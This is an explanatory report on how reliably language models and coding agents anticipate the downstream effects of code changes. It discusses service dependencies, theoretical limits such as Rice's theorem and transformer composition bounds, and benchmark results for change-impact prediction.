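# How reliably AI code generation anticipates the effects of a change on other systems

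## Services, dependencies and AI-written changes

Companies that run large websites, banks or shops usually split their software into services. A service is a program that a team runs and deploys separately, and that works with other programs over a network, a message queue or shared data. The split lets each team release new versions on its own schedule, but it also means that an edit to one program can change what another does. This is a downstream effect, a change in the behaviour of a component that depends, directly or through others, on the changed component.

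Change impact analysis is the task of working out which other parts of a system a change affects. The first edit is the seed change, and the impact set is everything else that it affects or that must change because of it. In *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, Seedat (2026) argues that finding the impact set takes more effort than making the edit. Language models now write a good part of the code in such systems, so how far a company can delegate changes to them depends partly on how well they do this analysis.

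### How services depend on one another

The most visible dependencies run through APIs, the addresses at which a service answers requests from other programs. Lercher, Glock and colleagues (2023), in *Microservice API Evolution in Practice*, interviewed 17 developers, architects and managers at 11 companies. On average, REST APIs, a common type of web interface, carried about two thirds of the communication in their systems. A program that uses such an API has to name the service it calls, so the dependency is visible in the caller's code.

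With a message queue, the sender sends its message to an intermediate program, the broker, which passes it on to whichever services have subscribed. The sender's code doesn't list these subscribers. Teams like this because they can add a subscriber without changing anything else, but Lercher and colleagues note that brokers also hide the dependencies between services.

Two services can depend on each other without exchanging messages, because they share a database table or because one uses a copy of the other's data. If one service deletes a row, the other may still have records that refer to it.

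Configuration includes the operating system under a program, its settings and the names other tools use to refer to it. Seedat collects documented failures of this kind. In March 2023, an automatic security update to the operating-system image used by the monitoring company Datadog deleted network routes and took roughly 50–60% of the machines in its clusters offline. Nothing in the application code referred to that image. On a smaller scale, if a new version of a program renames a measurement that an alarm watches by name, the alarm finds no data and never goes off, and no error message appears.

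Dependencies on timing are easy to overlook. A program that waits two seconds for an answer depends on getting it within that time, even if nobody promised it would. Programs can also depend on how fast another system runs under load. In November 2022, RevenueCat, which handles subscriptions for app makers, moved to a newer database version. Its rehearsals had checked data consistency and read speed but had never replayed writes. The new database lacked the statistics it needed to plan its queries, and most of the company's backend systems failed for several hours.

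A service's contract is what its users may rely on, written or unwritten, such as its data formats, meanings, errors and timing. The written part is usually the format. Lercher and colleagues interviewed 17 people, all of whom described their web interfaces in OpenAPI, a standard that covers the structure of requests and answers but not the behaviour behind them. In one example from the study, a balance has a tax flag next to it, and the formal description is the same whether the flag means that the balance includes tax or that it is deductible.

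### Why a team rarely sees all its dependents

Seven of the 17 participants lacked proper records of which services and teams used their services. Eight relied on what colleagues or managers happened to know; one developer said of such a person, "He just remembers most of the time." Six logged incoming calls, which identifies callers of an interface but not anyone who reads a copied table. Only three formally documented the messages they sent through queues. Fourteen found it hard to judge what a change would affect. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common the problems are across the industry. Still, the participants had ten years of experience on average, and the trouble they describe follows from a design that lets a team release changes without consulting other teams or even knowing about them.

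Some of the missing dependency information can be recovered from code. Abdelfattah and Cerny (2023), in *The Microservice Dependency Matrix*, did this for a public test system that sells train tickets and has 47 services, 42 of them built on the same Java framework. Their program compares every address at which a service accepts requests with every call in the other services' code, and matches them by path and parameters. It also matches data structures that have similar names and fields in different services. Three services, including the one that stores orders, had eight direct dependents each. But the analysis had access to the whole system's source code. A team that could see only its own code could have listed the services it calls, but not the services that call it.

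### An invented example: from euros to cents

In an invented online shop, the orders service has a field called "amount" that holds the price of an order in euros, so an order for a lamp has the value 49.90. The team switches to cents to avoid rounding errors, and the same order now has the value 4990. The field keeps its name and numeric type.

Three other programs use the field. Invoicing requests it through the orders interface. Fraud scoring receives it in a message from a queue, and holds every order above 1,000 euros until a person has checked it. A nightly sales report reads it from a table that a scheduled job copies from the orders database. After the change, no program crashes, but invoicing bills the customer 4,990 euros for the lamp, fraud scoring holds the order, and the report counts the sale at a hundred times its value. Each fault is a regression, meaning that the behaviour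 worked before the change, and each occurs in a program whose own code did not change.

Engineers have several checks that might catch this.

| Check | Invoicing (interface) | Fraud scoring (queue) | Nightly report (copied table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | No | No | No |
| Text search in the orders repository | Shows the interface, not its user | Shows the message, not its receiver | No |
| Unit test | No | No | No |
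| Contract test | Yes, if it compares a known price | Only if someone wrote one for the message | No |
| Canary release | If someone watches invoice totals | If someone watches the share of held orders | Only if it is still running at night |

A compiler translates source code into a runnable program and rejects code whose types do not match. Here one number has replaced another, so the types still match and the compiler accepts the change. It would also have accepted a renamed field, because it checks one service at a time. Lercher and colleagues point out that a break between services appears only when the first real call fails.

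A text search for "amount" in the orders repository finds the interface and the line that sends the message. From these, a careful reader can tell that the value leaves the service, but not where it goes. The copying job belongs to the data team and isn't in that repository. Searching every repository in the company would find more, but would still miss the report if the job stores the value under the name "revenue".

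Unit tests run a small piece of code by itself and compare the result with an expected one. The orders team has a test that expects 49.90, and it correctly fails. The team meant to change that value, so someone corrects the test. Invoicing's unit tests still pass because they use sample orders that the invoicing team typed in two years ago, in euros.

A contract test compares what a service returns with what one of its users expects. If the invoicing team supplied an order known to cost 49.90 and the test compares the value, a change of unit makes the test fail before the release. If the test only checks that "amount" is present and numeric, it passes. The test therefore catches the change only if somebody thought of the unit as part of the contract, and many teams would not have. All 17 participants in the interviews treated deleted or renamed fields as breaking changes, but only five did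 the same for changed behaviour, such as a timestamp in a different time zone.

In a canary release, the team first sends a small share of traffic, say 5% of orders, to the new version and monitors the results. The orders service has normal error rates and response times, but every order above ten euros on the new version now exceeds the fraud-scoring threshold. If fraud scoring normally holds 1% of orders, it now holds nearly 6%. This stops the release only if the fraud team's figures reach the people running it. The problem doesn't appear in the report until night, hours after a one-hour canary at noon has ended in a full release.

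Even so, the canary limits the blast radius, meaning how much of a system or how many users a faulty change harms. Only one customer in twenty receives a wrong invoice. Rolling back to the previous version then stops new errors, but the rows already stored in cents stay in the table among rows in euros until somebody repairs them.

### How a model writes code, and what an agent adds

A language model generates code the same way it generates other text. From the text so far, which may include an instruction and some files, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, often a word or part of a word. The software picks a fragment, appends it and repeats. The probabilities come from training on large amounts of existing text and code, usually followed by further training on tasks with feedback, such as whether a program passes its tests. A language model is therefore a pattern-based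 system, meaning that its output comes from regularities learned from data rather than from explicit rules or proof. The statistical risk models that some companies use to screen changes are also pattern-based.

A model given only the file that defines "amount" can write a correct conversion to cents. It may add that invoices could depend on the field, because in most shops they do. But neither the file nor the training data contains the fact that this shop's data team copies the table every night.

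A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands, edit code and run tests in a loop. Software called the scaffold gives the model these tools and manages its steps. When the model outputs a request, such as a search for "amount", the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text that the model uses for its next output. In the invented shop, an agent might find the field, edit it, run the unit tests, see one fail, correct the expected value and rerun the tests, which now all pass. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code. This is roughly what a new employee with access to a single repository would have done, and the three faults are still there. With access to all repositories, the same search would lead the agent to invoicing, and with access to the database's logs, it might lead to the copying job.

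Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how quickly the reach of AI agents has grown at the company. Until 2025, its staff mostly copied short snippets from a chat window, but its agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In one incident, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the live machines, and it isolated an obscure debugging flag in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. This is the company's own account of a success, and Claude was tracing an effect that had already happened. To predict the crash, it would have had to suspect the flag before the upgrade, with no failing jobs to experiment on.

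In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, Spiros Xanthos of Resolve AI gives another reason why access to running systems matters. He says most of the context an AI system needs is in the live system, not the code. John Callery-Coyne of ReflexAI warns in the same article that giving a model an enormous repository can make its input noisier. Both are executives of AI vendors, and neither offers measurements. Their remarks point to opposite risks, since an agent with too little access misses the copying job, while one with a great deal of access has to find it among thousands of irrelevant files.

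### How much code AI writes

The highest figures for the share of code written by AI come from companies that sell the models. Anthropic states in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that the prospectus does not define a contribution, and that no outside party has verified several of the company's operating metrics. Anthropic's earlier figure, over 80% for May 2026, is more clearly defined as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's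 *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

Ordinary firms were well below this in the spring. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies, in which agents accounted for 10.8% of merge requests (another name for pull requests) as of March 2026. That number may be out of date. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started 17% of pull requests on the code-hosting platform GitHub in March and over 40% in September, again by GitHub's own count. Lines and pull requests are different units, and GitHub also hosts hobby projects that no other service depends on. None of these figures measures how much AI-written code runs in systems like the invented shop.

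### Finding effects, respecting them, accepting the risk

Evidence can show whether an AI system finds a change's downstream effects, whether the code it writes accounts for them, or who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. A good result on one of these questions does not imply a good result on the others.

Researchers score how well a model finds effects by comparing its predicted impact set with the true one. Suppose a model names invoicing, fraud scoring, shipping and the login page as affected by the change to "amount". Precision, the share of predicted items that are right, is two out of four. Recall, the share of true items that the model found, is two out of three, because it missed the report. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.57. F1 weights false alarms and omissions equally, but an engineer would not. Someone can dismiss the false alarm about shipping in a few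 minutes, whereas the missed report will mislead the people who read it.

A system can avoid breaking its dependents without identifying any of them. For example, it could leave "amount" as it is and add a second field, "amount_cents", which other systems can adopt when they are ready. In the study by Lercher and colleagues, 11 of the 17 participants recommended extending an interface in this way. A system could also list all three dependents correctly but convert the invoices wrongly. Coding benchmarks measure the change itself, usually with fail-to-pass tests, which should begin to pass after the change, and pass-to-pass tests, which passed before and must still pass. The score covers only what someone wrote a test for. The shop has no test for the nightly report, so an agent could pass every test and still corrupt the report.

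Even the best analysis leaves some risk, for example because another team may have copied the table last week. Someone has to decide whether to release the change the day before the accounts close, and whether it would be acceptable to discover an error by sending wrong invoices to one customer in twenty for an hour. If an agent can merge and deploy without approval, whoever gave it that permission has already made these decisions, probably without considering invoices. The decisions depend on what the shop owes its customers and who may accept a loss on its behalf, so a higher F1 score or more passing tests can't settle them.

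## What theory says can be known about a change before it runs

Several theoretical arguments suggest that people who must accept the risk of a change cannot get a complete list of its effects beforehand. Some apply to any reader of the code, human or machine, while others apply only to the language models of a particular year.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the oldest of these results in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns semantic properties, which describe what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever returns a negative price. Whether the word "amount" occurs in the code is a syntactic property, which a text search can check. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Whether a new version behaves exactly like the old one is such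 a property.

The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. No program can do this in every case. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

No program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. Suppose such a checker existed, and take any program A. The old version of a small pricing program returns the price of an order. The new version first runs A, discards the result, and then returns the same price. If A finishes, the two versions give the same answers. If A runs forever, the new version never returns a price. Checking whether the two versions behave the same would therefore also determine whether A finishes, which no program can do for every A. The same construction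 works for other semantic properties.

This limit also applies to static analysis, which examines code without running it. A tool that always finishes and always answers yes or no to whether a change affects a dependent must be wrong about some programs. Its designers can only choose which kind of error it makes. Suppose the orders service calls invoicing only if a long calculation gives an odd number. A cautious tool reports the call as possible, which is a false alarm if the result is always even. A tool that reports only the calls it can confirm omits this one, and misses a real effect if the result is sometimes odd. A tool could reach perfect recall by reporting every service as affected, but that wouldn't help anyone identify the services that really are.

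Running the program doesn't remove the difficulty. A test can show that a program does something on one input, but a team can run only finitely many tests, and the program may behave differently on an input they didn't test.

The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it covers all possible programs, including deliberately awkward ones, and gives no estimate of how often an ordinary edit is a hard case. Engineers can also restrict what they write by using type systems, which exclude certain errors altogether but reject some harmless programs, and they can attach machine-checked proofs to their code. A real computer has finite memory, so one could in theory go through all its states, but the number of possible states for a single kilobyte has more than 2,400 digits. The switch from euros to cents isn't one of the hard cases, and an engineer with the code of all three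 dependents open would probably see the problem in minutes.

Rice's theorem also applies to people, since any review method that an engineer could write down step by step is a program. Nobody has found a person who can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, even by using insight instead of a fixed procedure. A language model of any size is also a program. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either a human reviewer or a model.

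### Information missing from the code

Rice's theorem holds even for a checker that has the complete program. Teams that work on one service of many usually have much less, and then a simpler argument applies. Two shops could have identical orders repositories, but only one has a data team that copies the orders table every night. An agent that can read only the repository can't tell the shops apart, so any firm answer about whether the table is copied is wrong for one of them. If seven in ten shops make such copies, the agent can still guess "yes" and be right 70% of the time. To do better, it needs information from outside the repository, and a more capable model doesn't supply that.

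A written contract covers only part of what other systems depend on, a limit described by Hyrum's law. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, noticed while changing widely used code that even the simplest edits caused failures in distant systems. He concluded that once an interface has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the contract promises. Users can even come to rely on bugs. For example, a service may return a customer's orders with the oldest first only because its database stores them that way. Another team's program takes the last order in the list as the newest. When the orders move to a different database, that program begins to pick the wrong one, although the sequence was never documented.

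Hyrum's law is an observation from experience with very large systems, not a theorem. Nobody has established how many users a service needs before the law holds, so it may not apply to a service with three known users. Where it does hold, reading the changed service more closely won't reveal the effect on its users, because the dependence is in their code. An agent with access to that code could find the dependence in many cases.

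Other dependencies, such as those on configuration, aren't in anybody's code. Whether a branch of the code ever runs may depend on what customers order, which only live traffic shows. The accountants and the orders team may also have agreed, without writing it down, that nobody corrects an order after the last day of the month. A company can give an agent its settings and traffic logs, but not an unwritten agreement. Even the logs may be incomplete, since a month of them won't include a tax report that runs once a year.

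### Naur's argument that a program is more than its text

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that even full documentation cannot capture the main product of programming, which is a "theory" in the programmers' heads. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know what each part of it corresponds to in the world and why that part is as it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already handles. Naur held that such resemblances, like those between faces or tunes, cannot be reduced to rules. He concluded that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

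In his main case, group A had written a compiler that worked well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group A gave group B the annotated code, long written design discussions and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases group B ignored facilities discussed at length in the documentation and proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. Members of group A spotted these cases at once and proposed simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

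Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The people who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, and used little besides the annotated code and what they already knew. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, but regularly had problems because they misunderstood the documentation.

More documents might not have helped group B in Naur's compiler case, because the facts it needed were in the documents it had and it didn't use them. This weakens an argument a company could make today, that its agents have far more to go on because they can search telemetry (the measurements and logs that running systems produce), documents, and records of why earlier teams made their decisions. The damage in Naur's case was to the design, though. Group B got the compiler it wanted, and Naur points out that programmers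 can often make a modification in many ways that all behave correctly and differ only in how well they fit the theory. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders spoil a design, but weaker evidence that they can't foresee which other programs a change will break.

The reply is more plausible in the monitoring case. The fault-finders learned from years of watching the system fail, and telemetry and incident reports preserve part of that experience in a form an agent can search. But the customers' programmers had a record and did not understand it well enough, and an agent may have the same problem.

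Naur's point about rules is now a much weaker argument against machines. In 1985 it was natural to assume that a computer could only follow rules someone had spelled out, but pattern-based systems now recognise faces without written criteria. Naur may therefore be right that nobody can state the resemblances, but wrong that only people can use them. However, a model has learned from many other programs and may not have been trained on the one it is changing. If it starts each task with no memory of the last, it is like a new team trying to revive a dead program from its documents. Naur expected such a team to arrive, after much work, at a theory that might not match the code. Notes that an agent keeps between tasks could narrow this gap, but experiments are needed to show by how much.

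Naur offered no experiments. His evidence is two cases, and he says that some of his material came from other people. He complained that nobody had properly tested the programming methods of his day, but his own view had not been properly tested either. His evidence is too weak to support "strictly impossible", though it does support the narrower claim that records contain only what somebody thought worth recording. For example, telemetry can show that invoicing reads "amount" a thousand times a day, but not whether the shop would rather send its invoices late or send them with errors.

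### Multi-step reasoning in transformers

Even with all the records, someone has to follow the links. If orders feed a table, the table feeds a report and the report feeds the accounts, then a change to orders may affect the accounts. Computer scientists call the general problem of finding which points can be reached from a starting point along one-way links "reachability". Early results on transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, suggested they would do badly at problems like this.

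*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and accuracy on all the tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps. For four-digit by two-digit products, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the intermediate steps. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen in training.

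Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for a mathematical cause. They studied tasks that require combining two facts from a prompt, such as finding the profession of John's mother from a list of mothers and a list of professions. In each layer of a transformer, a number of "attention heads" collect information from the whole prompt into a short summary. Describing an arbitrary list for *n* people takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. With *H* heads, *d* numbers per head and *p* bits per number, the layer's summary can hold only *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits about the list. If that is less than *n* log₂ *n*, some pairs of different lists produce the same summary, and the layer must give a wrong answer for one of them. This is the same argument as the one about the two shops, except that here the information is in the prompt and gets lost inside the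 model.

The bound is loose. With 100 heads, 100 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, it begins to apply at just under 12,000 people, and at 24,000 it guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 18%. It also covers only a single layer, while real models have many. Peng and colleagues showed that transformers with several layers can't solve reachability on large enough inputs unless a widely accepted conjecture about computer memory is false. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) later extended the composition result to several layers.

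Most of these limits apply to a model that has to answer at once. A model can also write out intermediate steps and read them back as input, a technique called chain of thought, which recent "thinking" models learn in training. In one composition task from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a model without such steps was right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among the five possible answers. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), transformers still can't solve reachability if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If it can grow as a fixed power of that length, they can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded the same way, including reachability.

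Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, review this work and add that with unlimited steps a transformer can simulate any computer program. These results describe what a model could do with some setting of its internal numbers, which training may not find. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between such worst-case results and the behaviour of trained models a central open problem.

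Experiments still show a large practical gain from thinking before answering. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired words with numbers, then asked them to add up the numbers for a given series of words. The task requires accurate execution but no planning. They counted how many words a model could handle in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four. Its thinking counterpart R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

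Language models still lose accuracy rapidly over long sequences of simple steps, according to *LEAD* (2026). Isolating each step helped more than shortening the text the model had to read. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) isolated every move in a 20-disk puzzle that needs over a million moves. The system sampled several answers for each move, chose among them by vote, and finished without a mistake. The right move in that puzzle follows from the current position of the disks, but a search for dependents seldom divides into steps that are so easy to check.

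A coding agent can also avoid much of the problem by writing a short program to search a dependency graph, such as the one Abdelfattah and Cerny extracted from their train-ticket system, instead of tracing dependencies in its own text. The program will reliably follow thousands of links, but it will miss anything reachable only through a link that isn't in the graph.

### Ten dependents at 95% each

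Even if an agent rarely misses any one dependent, it is likely to miss at least one when a change has many. Suppose a change has ten dependents and the agent finds each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all ten is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so it misses at least one in about four changes out of ten.

| Probability of finding each dependent | Probability of finding all ten | Most dependents with at least an even chance of finding all |
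|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 692 |

Dziri and colleagues proved a general version of this result for calculations made of many independent parts, and presented it as a reason to expect transformers to fail on large problems. They also note that it applies to any good but imperfect solver, which would include an engineer working through a list of services. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to work out how many parts a solver can handle at a given accuracy. Improving from 95% to 99% looks minor on a single dependent, but it raises the number of dependents an agent can assess with at least an even chance of getting them all right from 13 to 68. The 95% is an assumption, and only tests on real changes can supply the true value.

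The figure of 0.60 also assumes that misses are independent. If the agent still finds each dependent 95% of the time but the misses are related, the probability of finding all ten can be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95. It is 0.95 if the misses always come together, for instance because all ten programs read one table that the agent may not know about. In that case the agent misses all ten dependents in the remaining 5% of changes. The average is still half a missed dependent per change, as it is with independent misses, but missing all ten at once causes a much larger outage.

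An early miss can also make later ones more likely. If the only route to the report leads through the table, an agent that overlooks the table will also overlook the report. Sinha and colleagues also found that a model made more mistakes on later turns when they inserted wrong answers into the record of its earlier turns. Larger models were no less prone to this, but the thinking models they tested were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

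The assumption of independence matters most when a company adds a second check. If a second reviewer also finds 95% of the dependents, and its misses are independent of the first reviewer's, the two together find all ten dependents about 97.5% of the time. Two language models are unlikely to do so well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same answer, and that more accurate models did so more often.

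*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a legal test. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Legal questions are very different from code, and a list of dependents doesn't have to come from a vote. A team could investigate every service that any of the models names, though this would produce more false alarms. It would find dependents that only some of the models missed, but not a nightly copy that none of them had access to.

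### Which limits a better model would remove

Rice's theorem sets a limit in principle that will hold for every future model and engineer. It rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but not a very good one for the programs companies write. The argument from the two identical repositories is just as strict, but it applies only when the agent has no information beyond the repository.

Most of the difficulty that Hyrum's law and Naur describe therefore comes from missing data. Companies can reduce it by giving the agent access to their other repositories, logs and decision records, and by writing down agreements that people now only remember. Naur also questions whether a newcomer would use such records well, but his two cases can't show whether a language model would.

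The composition results hold for a transformer that must answer in one pass, but coding agents seldom have to. The measured error rates apply to particular models and can change quickly, as the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 shows. Still, a company whose agents can't see which systems read the orders table would gain little by waiting for the next model.

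## Tests that ask a model to predict what a change affects

The example of ten dependents assumed that an agent finds each one 95% of the time. Researchers who tried to measure this rate on real changes, mostly in open-source Java projects, found much lower values. In the most carefully labelled of these tests, the best method found about a third of the affected code. That figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted as affected and how much of the code the model could see.

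### How such a test works

Most of these tests start from a commit, a set of edits that a developer saved together. The researchers give the model the code as it was just before the commit, tell it which edit led to the others (the seed change), and ask which other parts of the code have to change as a result. The correct answer is the rest of the commit, sometimes after a person has removed unrelated edits.

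In the invented shop, the model named four parts, two of them correctly, and three were truly affected, so its precision was 50% and its recall 67%. The formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 57%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by listing half the codebase. If it listed 300 methods, including all three correct ones, recall would be 100% but F1 only 2%. An answer with no correct item scores zero, even if it names the right class but the wrong method within it.

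### GPT-5 without a local copy of the code

*A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 40 commits from 14 Java projects. The researchers labelled the seed changes, the edits that triggered the others, by hand because ALEXANDRIA, the dataset that supplied the commits, doesn't record them. In their example, a developer changes a counter from an ordinary whole number to an `AtomicInteger`, a type that several parts of a program can safely update at once. The program must create an `AtomicInteger` object before using it, so the code that sets up the surrounding class now has to do this. The change to the counter is the seed change, and the set-up code it affects is the impact set.

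GPT-5's median F1 was 0, which means that it named no correct items on at least half of the commits. Its third-quartile score was 0.22, so it scored at least that on a quarter of them. But in this version of the test, the model received only the names of the seed changes. Those would show that the counter had changed but not how, and a human engineer couldn't do much with that either. With the code difference (the lines removed and added), the third quartile rose to 0.40, but the median stayed at 0.

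The model also had no local copy of the project and browsed the repository on GitHub through a web-search tool, so it could open pages but couldn't compile the code or run a command to list every caller of a method. The smaller GPT-5-mini, which did worse, didn't open any folder from the right version of the project for 22 of the 40 commits in the second experiment. A coding agent normally has the files on disk, so the study is good evidence that a model with poor access to the code does badly at this task, but weak evidence about what GPT-5 could have done as an agent.

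### katIA: a static analysis that a language model corrects

The same researchers then built a better method and a larger dataset, Constantinople, which they describe in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026). The dataset has 263 commits from 22 Java projects. They labelled its 1,931 changed methods, fields and classes by hand as 498 seeds, 1,327 effects of those seeds and 106 unrelated edits. The average commit has about five effects.

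The katIA tool first runs a static analysis on the version before the commit. If the seed is a method, the analysis lists the methods that call it and the methods it calls. For a field, it lists the methods that read or write it, and for a class, the classes that use or extend it and those it uses or extends. The analysis follows only one link from the seed, so it misses indirect dependencies, and it finds nothing for a seed the commit adds.

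A language model then receives this list with the seed changes and the bug report that led to them, and can delete or add items. The simpler variant uses a single prompt. In the other, one agent collects evidence about each item, a second edits the list, and a third only formats it.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1, full names | F1, looser matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% | 15.6% |
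| katIA, one prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.7% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 18.5% |
| katIA, one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| katIA, one prompt, Qwen3 Coder Plus | 32.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| katIA, three agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% | 33.3% |
| RIPPLE, GPT-4o | – | – | – | 25.0% |

Precision and recall are based on full names, which include the package and a method's parameter types. The looser matching compares only the class and the simple name. All values are averages over commits, so F1 can be lower than both precision and recall.

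With one prompt, Gemini mostly filtered the static analysis results, doubling their precision and leaving recall almost unchanged. The three agents raised recall by more than ten points, but Stengg and colleagues didn't test whether this came from dividing the task or from making more model calls. The whole procedure cost well under one US cent per commit.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cheap model from 2025 that was already old when the researchers ran their tests in July 2026. They chose it for the three-agent version partly because it was consistent. It gave identical answers in three repeated runs for 262 of the 263 commits, compared with 110 for Qwen3 Coder Plus and 57 for GPT-5.4 Mini. None of the models could open the project's source code. So 29.1% is the best result for this method with an inexpensive model and little access. A current agent working in the full repository could do considerably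 better, but measuring the difference would require a separate test.

The comparison with RIPPLE is rough. Yadavally and Nguyen built RIPPLE to plan a change from the bug report and then pick affected methods from a set produced by dependency analysis. They tested it on 100 commits, covered only methods, and used the changed method with the most dependencies as the seed. An older system, ATHENA, ranks methods with a smaller neural network that also uses a dependency graph. Its developers used each changed method in a commit as the seed in turn, which gave 4,405 tasks, many of them in the wrong direction. In the counter example, one of the two tasks would be to predict what follows from a change to the set-up code.

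### Higher recall on requirements documents

GPT-4o, the model behind RIPPLE, did much better on the related problem of predicting which requirements, written in ordinary prose, a proposed change affects. Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) used it for this in their system ProReFiCIA, described in *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis*. In one of their examples, the proposed change replaces a network protocol in a satellite data-link system. This affects the requirements on internal network management, but not one that mentions the old protocol only for compatibility with other systems. A text search for the protocol's name would wrongly flag that requirement.

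ProReFiCIA puts the complete list of requirements into one prompt and asks the model which ones a change affects. It then asks again about the requirements the model didn't select, since models tend to overlook items in the middle of a long text. Finally, it filters the combined list. The test had 192 requirements and 11 changes, which affected 33 requirements in total. The first pass found 23 of these, and the second raised the number to 28. Average recall per change was 85.7%, and it rose to 95.8% when the system could also consult documents about the satellite domain.

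There were also 30 false alarms, so a little under half of the predictions were right. That is tolerable here because an engineer has only five or six predicted requirements to check for each change, about 3% of the document. Asking about the requirements one at a time found all 33 but gave 252 false alarms.

The test is small, so each missed requirement lowers recall by about three points. The task is also easier than katIA's, for reasons that have little to do with prose. The model is given every candidate and only has to choose, whereas the models in katIA had to name methods in code they couldn't open. The orders team in the invented shop is in the same position as the katIA models, because nobody can give it a complete list of candidates.

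### What a commit leaves out

A commit records what a developer edited, which can differ from what the change affected. In the shop, the commit that switched "amount" to cents contained only the field and one corrected unit test. An answer key made from this commit would include none of the three programs that went wrong. A model that correctly warned about invoicing would lose precision, while a model that missed all three programs would lose no recall. This kind of test therefore misgrades the cases a company most wants to catch, in which a commit caused trouble because somebody forgot a dependent.

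The answer key can also require too much. Constantinople's includes newly added methods, so to get full marks a model may have to guess the name of a method that nobody has written yet.

Even experts who see the finished commit disagree about what caused what. Three of them labelled the same 100 commits for Constantinople. On average, the items that both experts in a pair marked as affected made up 51% of the items that either marked. If one expert's list were the answer key for the other's, that overlap would give an F1 of about 68%. The experts also only had to sort edits they could see, while a model has to find them in a whole project. For 27 bug reports, the sample happened to contain the same edits in more than one commit, and the labels agreed completely for only 18. A realistic maximum score for katIA is therefore well below 100%, though still far above 29%.

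Stengg and colleagues also dropped 117 of the 400 sampled commits because they lacked either a seed or an effect. The test therefore can't show whether a model recognises a change that affects nothing else or raises a false alarm. They excluded configuration files, test files and commits that touched more than five Java files. All the projects are public, so the models may have seen some of the commits in training, which would make the scores too high.

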